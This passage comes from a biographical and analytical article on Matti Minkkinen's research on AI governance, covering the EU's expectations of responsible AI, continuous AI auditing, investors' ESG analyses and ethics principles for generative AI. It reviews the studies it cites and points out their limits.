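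This suggests that others find the framework usable, but it is weak evidence that the framework ensures compliance. Burns and colleagues worked only from documents and did not match the tasks to the Act's individual articles. They attributed the good fit to the attention AIGA's researchers had paid to the draft law, as those researchers had themselves reported. They also noted that each algorithm would need its own assessment, and that some of DYNAMO's algorithms did not exist yet. They had still to put the framework into practice, which was their next step.

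Empirical evidence was scarce across the field. For their 2023 literature review, *AI governance*, Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues searched three databases for work published between 2010 and 2021. Of the 1,071 records they found, 82 passed the first screening, and references and citations led them to another 15. They scored these 97 articles for quality and kept 68, of which 61 were conceptual, four were literature reviews and only three were empirical studies.

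The review sorted the literature into four themes, each with a corresponding gap: technology, stakeholders and context, regulation, and processes. Researchers knew little about how organisations implement AI governance, paid little attention to its context, could not say how effective ethical principles and regulation were, and had not turned governance processes into workable procedures. The quality score partly depended on citations, which may have favoured established topics, and the review left out medical databases. Neither choice is likely to explain such a lopsided result. The hourglass model directly addresses the lack of workable procedures, but without published results from its use, it does little to close the other gaps.

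### Expectations of responsible AI

The hourglass model concerned single organisations, but in a study published online in April 2022, Minkkinen, Zimmer and Mäntymäki examined the network around them. EU institutions hoped that developers, users, auditors, researchers and regulators would form an "ecosystem" for responsible AI. This ecosystem existed mainly in plans at the time, so the researchers studied what people expected of it. Minkkinen had already examined how lobbyists used anticipatory storylines to influence privacy law. In this case, the EU itself presented the storyline and others responded to it.

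The researchers first analysed five documents that the European Commission and its expert group published between 2018 and 2020. They were looking for the EU's "technological frame", a term from information systems research for the assumptions, expectations and knowledge about a technology that a group shares. They found four main expectations:

- Trust is the foundation of responsible AI.
- Ethics and competitiveness support each other.
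- Europe should follow its own approach, based on its values.
- Europe can lead the world in responsible AI.

The four form a chain of argument in which people will adopt AI if they trust it, ethical rules create that trust and give European products a good reputation, and Europe can then spread its approach abroad.

The researchers then interviewed 15 AI developers, researchers, consultants and other experts, five of them in Finland, four in Germany and the rest in Britain, the United States, Switzerland and Canada. The interviews lasted an hour on average. The interviewers asked about the benefits of responsible AI, the obstacles to it and the actors involved, but did not present the EU's expectations, to see whether the interviewees would raise them unprompted. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts separately and compared their results. The researchers distinguished five types of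 what they called "expectation work", deliberate efforts to create and negotiate expectations.

| Type | What the expert does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing | Repeats an expectation | Trust matters when AI affects people's finances |
| Translating | Draws practical consequences from it | AI auditors need a professional association |
| Extending | Adds a new vision to it | Consumers' choices could steer the whole ecosystem |
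| Scrutinizing | Questions its logic or credibility | Some groups have never trusted their governments |
| Rooting | Confronts it with real-world obstacles | Commercial interests often win over transparency |

The first three types agree with the EU's frame and the last two challenge it. Criticism can still strengthen an expectation if its supporters deal with the problem. The experts mostly repeated the expectation about trust, but none simply repeated the one about European leadership. Some proposed ways to achieve that leadership, while others pointed to earlier EU projects that had disappointed, or to the power of Facebook and Twitter.

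The study convincingly describes how experts respond to an official vision, but it cannot show that their responses changed the vision. The three authors acknowledged that they had not traced what happened to the frame afterwards, and that the experts were talking to interviewers, not to the EU. Minkkinen's earlier study of privacy lobbying had a similar gap between what people say about the future and what happens to the rules. The researchers also found some of the experts through their own networks and AI communities, where people are likely to already take the idea of responsible AI seriously.

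AIGA was itself trying to create such an ecosystem. The University of Turku interview, published the same month, describes the aim of having one in Finland within about five years, in which consulting firms could audit other companies' AI. The result was a report, *Roadmap to competitive and socially responsible artificial intelligence* (Minkkinen, 2023), which Minkkinen wrote with the project's consortium for organisations that use AI or plan to. It identifies six drivers: the shift from ethical principles to governance, the commercial potential of responsible AI, standards, the automation of governance, business ecosystems and pressure from stakeholders. It also proposes five areas for research, including the governance of complex AI systems and the links between AI governance and corporate sustainability.

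In the interview, Minkkinen argued that people should not see fairness and intelligibility as opposed to profit, and said the project was looking for ways to build responsible AI into companies' business models. This is close to the EU's second expectation, which several experts in his own study had doubted. One thought responsible AI might be good for society but bad for business. The more hopeful view was a natural starting point for a project with commercial aims and corporate partners, but AIGA still had to show that it was true.

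Minkkinen observed that people can find an AI system's decisions hard to understand because it may process information quite differently from a human mind. Viljanen gave the example of a choice between an intelligible system that detects 90 percent of cases of a disease and an unintelligible one that detects 98 percent, where insisting on intelligibility would mean missing more cases. Mäntymäki noted that in Europe algorithms usually make a recommendation and a human takes the final decision, and wondered how often the human departs from the recommendation; if this hardly ever happens, human control is mostly nominal.

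In Minkkinen's own modest and friendly vision, an AI system could register that someone had moved to a new town and suggest hobbies that might interest them. In his dissertation two years earlier, he had warned that those who control predictive systems take over part of the work of imagining a person's future. Suggesting hobbies is a mild case of this, and many newcomers would welcome it, but he did not discuss how the system would learn of the move or whether the person could refuse.

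## AI auditing, generative AI and his present position, 2022 to 2026

The hourglass model sets out what an organisation should do to govern its AI systems. An auditor then checks whether the organisation has done it and whether the systems behave as they should. Minkkinen began publishing on AI auditing in 2022, mostly with Mäntymäki and Joakim Laine, a researcher at Turku School of Economics. Minkkinen and Samuli Laato had supervised Laine's master's thesis, *Ethics-based AI auditing core drivers and dimensions* (Laine, 2021).

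### Continuous auditing

Auditors traditionally examine a system at fixed intervals. In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) argued that this approach suits learning systems poorly. A system that adapts to new data can comply with a rule on the day of the audit and break it a month later. Human-led audits are also slow compared with how fast such a system operates and changes. Minkkinen and his colleagues acknowledged that many AI systems are fairly static models that developers update from time to time. The problem is greatest for systems that keep adapting, such as some that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its actions.

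They took their solution from financial auditing. In 1989, the accounting researchers Groomer and Murthy introduced continuous auditing, in which software checks business transactions as they occur, or soon afterwards, and reports exceptions to an auditor. Minkkinen and colleagues defined continuous auditing of AI as an electronic support system that helps auditors by automatically assessing, in real time or close to it, whether an AI system is consistent with the relevant norms and standards. They left ethical principles out of the definition because software cannot check a principle such as fairness until somebody has turned it into a norm or standard. They expected the method to suit internal auditors best, since it requires constant access to the system.

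In an invented example, a bank uses a model to decide on loan applications and retrains it every month. The bank requires the approval rate for applicants over 60 to stay within five percentage points of the rate for younger applicants with similar finances. In January the gap is two points, and the model passes its yearly audit. In March the retrained model begins to favour people who use the bank's mobile app, which fewer older customers do, and the gap grows to nine points. The auditor doesn't find this until the following January, after ten months of unfair decisions.

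A continuous audit would recalculate the gap every night from the previous 30 days of decisions. If applications arrived at a steady rate, the figure would pass five points about two weeks after the change, and the software would alert an auditor to investigate the cause. But the software calculates only the gap the bank specified. It would not detect unfair treatment of people with a foreign first language, and it could not assess whether five points is the right limit. The bank would still need a broader review from time to time.

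### Few suitable tools

Minkkinen and colleagues then searched academic publications and reports by companies and public bodies for tools and frameworks that could do this work. They gave each a point for every criterion it met. Their scoring table lists 38 items, although the totals in their text add up to 35. The counts below come from the table.

| Criterion | What it requires | Items that met it |
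|---|---|---|
| Real time | The audit takes place as events occur, or nearly so | 15 |
| Repetition | The audit process recurs regularly | 8 |
| Data collection | The process gathers and evaluates data | 18 |
| Automation | The audit runs automatically | 20 |
| Predetermined criteria | Someone sets the criteria in advance | 25 |
| Legal requirement | The audit serves to meet a legal duty | 18 |

Eight items scored five or six points, 11 scored three or four, and 19 scored two or fewer. The top eight included Fairlearn, an open-source Microsoft toolkit that measures and reduces unfairness in AI models, and capAI, a University of Oxford procedure for assessing whether a system conforms to the EU's AI Act. The three authors concluded that few of the existing frameworks were directly suitable for continuous auditing and that many covered only one sector or problem.

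The scores are probably too high. Minkkinen and his co-authors considered only real-time operation, repetition and automation essential to continuous auditing, because ordinary audits also collect data, apply set criteria and serve legal duties. Z-Inspection, a process for assessing whether AI is trustworthy, got all three of its points for these ordinary features and was still rated moderately suitable. Only eight of the 38 items met all three essential criteria. Those eight include guidance from the British and Singaporean data protection authorities, although guidance can only recommend continuous checks, not run them.

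The authors also considered adapting financial auditing software. Because this software is built around business records such as purchase orders and invoices, a developer would first have to decide whether to audit a single AI system or an organisation's whole use of AI, and which parts of the work to leave to people.

Another problem with automated auditing is that people who cannot understand an AI system may not understand the system that audits it either, and may need another one to audit that. Minkkinen and colleagues recommended keeping the auditing software simple and transparent, and suggested that certification could help people trust it. They hoped automation would free human auditors for work that requires judgement. Simple, transparent software is a sensible choice for a check like the bank's, which anyone with the data can repeat, but it will not detect every kind of harm.

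### The missing standards

Two years later, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, called continuous AI auditing promising but found its methods immature. Without clear standards, requirements and technical tools, they argued, it was unclear how to audit continuously. Most AI audits were still manual, laborious and one-off. Some so-called tools were only sets of guidelines, and the actual programs were hard to combine.

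In their own answer, they defined AI auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant evidence for answering specific questions about a system, then drew requirements from two of their research projects. In one, a federal agency used AI to extract information from environmental permits, and its staff wanted to know the system's average confidence for each type of information over time. In the other, a platform held health data for several small companies, and its operators needed to know whether the software had checked users' consent when it collected data.

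Waltersdorfer and colleagues derived four requirements from these cases: identify the relevant records over the system's life cycle, collect them flexibly, automate their collection and management, and make them easy to analyse. Their blueprint, AuditMAI, covers the knowledge, process and technical architecture needed to meet these requirements, and a prototype called AuditBox implements part of it.

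The blueprint addresses the lack of tools better than the lack of standards. An auditor with a complete log of the bank's loan decisions still needs someone to decide how large a gap between age groups is acceptable. Minkkinen and colleagues had hoped the AI Act could provide an overall framework, because the proposal required providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after putting them on the market, but they noted that the proposal left the practical details largely open.

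### Investors as auditors

In another AIGA study, Minkkinen asked who might press companies to do more than the law requires. Many investors already assess companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues such as emissions, working conditions and corruption, mainly to reduce financial risk. In *What about investors?*, Minkkinen, Niukkanen and Mäntymäki (2022) asked whether these analyses could also serve as a form of ethics-based AI auditing, which checks a system or organisation against ethical principles. An AI audit usually examines one system, whereas an investor assesses a whole company, which may use many.

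Anniina Niukkanen collected and analysed the data from interviews with five senior Finnish experts. Two were chief executives of companies that make AI products, and three worked on responsible investment at a bank, a pension insurer and an asset manager. Minkkinen had supervised Niukkanen's master's thesis, *Taking the responsible use of AI into account in ESG analyses* (Niukkanen, 2021).

All five said responsible AI was not yet an everyday topic for investors. They expected investors to notice a risk mainly after a public controversy. They disagreed about whether existing ESG ratings could cover AI, and some did not know enough to judge. One saw a company's lack of AI principles as a warning sign. Another thought the worst outcome would be investors ticking a box because a company had published principles, without anyone asking whether it followed them.

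Minkkinen and colleagues identified four bottlenecks:

- Investors learn of AI problems only after harm has occurred.
- There are few usable measures of how responsibly a whole organisation uses AI.
- Investors cannot trace the effects of AI that a company buys from its suppliers.
- Companies lack guidance on conflicts between aims such as privacy and transparency.

They also pointed out that the companies know far more about their AI than the investors who assess them do, and asked whether specialised rating agencies might emerge.

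Five interviews in one country can identify obstacles but cannot show how common they are, and the authors presented the study as exploratory. The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and investors' awareness may have grown since. A more lasting difficulty is that ESG investors look for issues that affect a company's financial results, so they have little reason to act on an AI system that harms people at no cost to the company. Rating agencies also often disagree about the same company. The authors warned against relying on investors alone.

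### What ethics-based auditing covers

A continuous audit needs precise norms, and an ESG rating needs measures. In *Ethics-based AI auditing*, Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024) examined whether research on auditing could supply them. They searched four databases for work published before March 2022 and found 3,331 records. Two rounds of screening left 110 studies, whose reference lists led to 30 more. Of these 140, they kept the 93 that discussed ethical principles at some length. The review and Laine's earlier thesis, which covered the same subject with 50 articles, found the same four principles to be the most important.

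The researchers sorted the 93 studies by a list of 11 principles that Anna Jobin and colleagues had drawn from AI ethics guidelines in 2019. Eight of the principles appeared in the studies, and many studies discussed more than one. The counts below come from the review's table. For a few principles, the figure in the review's text is one higher or lower.

| Principle | Studies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
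| Justice and fairness | 83 | Bias, discrimination, equality and redress |
| Transparency | 54 | Explanations and access to information |
| Non-maleficence | 41 | Avoiding harm, including safety and security |
| Responsibility | 39 | Accountability and liability |
| Privacy | 25 | Personal information |
| Trust | 22 | Confidence in AI systems |
| Beneficence | 20 | Well-being and the common good |
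| Freedom and autonomy | 13 | Consent, choice and self-determination |

No study discussed the other three principles: sustainability, dignity and solidarity.

Even fairness, the most popular principle, has no agreed meaning. One researcher cited in the studies had counted at least 21 mathematical definitions of it. A common distinction is between group fairness, under which groups receive similar treatment or outcomes, and individual fairness, under which similar individuals do. The bank's rule in the example above is a group measure, so a model could satisfy it while giving different answers to two applicants of the same age with almost identical finances. Before a continuous audit starts, whoever programs it therefore has to make an ethical choice that the literature does not settle.

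Laine and colleagues also asked whom this research helps. They found six groups of stakeholders: developers and deployers of AI systems, the wider public, researchers, auditors, users and regulators. The studies offered them three kinds of knowledge:

- Cognitive contributions are guidance, such as help for developers and regulators in making sense of rules.
- Pragmatic contributions are methods, tools and frameworks for carrying out audits.
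- Normative contributions are awareness and empowerment, which help users and the public understand AI systems and gain some control over them.

Most contributions were pragmatic, and most of the tools addressed fairly narrow technical problems. The researchers suggested that bias receives so much attention partly because it is suited to formal measurement, unlike job losses or autonomous warfare. They found no studies aimed at investors and were surprised to find none aimed at managers, who have to answer for their organisations' AI systems.

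The counts reflect what researchers wrote about, which may differ from what matters most to the people an AI system affects. The review also left out reports by companies and public bodies, which may contain more material for managers. Its search ended in early 2022, before almost all research on chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### New principles for generative AI

The same three researchers turned to generative AI in *Understanding the Ethics of Generative AI* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2025). Earlier AI ethics had mostly concerned systems that make or support decisions, for example on credit or medical diagnoses. Generative AI produces text, images and other content. Its output is open-ended and hard to predict, so auditors of a chatbot have no measure as obvious as comparing loan approvals between two groups.

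The researchers conducted a scoping review, a preliminary survey of the literature on a new topic. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, and selected 27 articles that listed ethical principles or issues for generative AI. They then compared these lists with Jobin's 11 principles.

All 11 appeared, but privacy and the avoidance of harm received more attention than in earlier AI ethics, and transparency received less. Privacy is a concern partly because a language model can reproduce personal information from its training data. With the right prompts, OpenAI's early model GPT-2 had revealed a person's full name, work address, phone number and email address. Sustainability also became more prominent, while dignity and solidarity each appeared in only one article.

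Laine and colleagues added six principles:

- Truthfulness, given the risk of misinformation
- Respect for intellectual property
- Human-centric design, which concerns how people and the systems interact
- Sociocultural responsibility, which concerns the effects of generative AI on different societies and cultures
- Recognition of malicious uses, such as deception
- Robustness

They explained that "new" meant more prominent than with earlier AI, since none of the six concerns was entirely novel. They also acknowledged overlaps. For instance, recognising malicious uses is close to avoiding harm, and truthfulness is close to transparency. The list is therefore more useful as a checklist than as evidence that generative AI needs a separate ethics.

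In an organisation with 17 principles, some will conflict. For example, being transparent about how a system works may mean disclosing sensitive data. The researchers proposed three "meta-principles" for handling such conflicts: rank the principles to separate fundamental from supporting ones, work out which pairs contradict each other and how, and continuously monitor the fundamental ones, because the systems and their uses keep changing. The last is similar to continuous auditing and has the same main difficulty, since somebody would first have to turn a principle such as sociocultural responsibility into a standard that an auditor can check.

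The University of Turku lists Minkkinen's other 2025 paper on generative AI, *AI Governance as a Mediator Between Institutional Pressures and Workplace Use of Generative AI*, as a peer-reviewed conference paper. In such research, a mediator is an intermediate step through which one factor influences another, and institutional pressures are outside demands such as laws, professional norms and the example of competitors. The paper's subject is close to that of the hourglass model.

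### Later futures research and current post

Minkkinen also continued to publish on the future. A 2023 article in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* concerns knowledge creation, capabilities and relations in Finland's "distributed" policy foresight system. Foresight is systematic work by governments or other organisations to explore possible futures before making decisions. Also in 2023, he did editorial work on a special issue of the *Journal of Futures Studies* about planetary health and wellbeing.

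In 2024 he combined his two fields in *Narrative approach to futures*, a paper for the European Conference on Information Systems about a future-oriented perspective on responsible digital transformation. Narratives about the future had also been central to his research on privacy law. On the University of Turku portal, he still describes his research as including foresight and futures consciousness as well as responsible AI, and he lists scenarios and causal layered analysis among his areas of expertise.

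In April 2026, his University of Turku profile listed him as a postdoctoral researcher in information systems science and a docent at Turku School of Economics. Docent is a Finnish academic title that recognises expertise, not a salaried post. A July 2024 copy of the profile lists the same research post but not the docent title, so he probably received the title between those dates. An undated page of his University of Turku research group lists him as a senior researcher in the Department of Management and Entrepreneurship. That page is probably older, as it describes his work on privacy, foresight and futures consciousness but doesn't mention AI. The most recent publications on his profile are from 2025.
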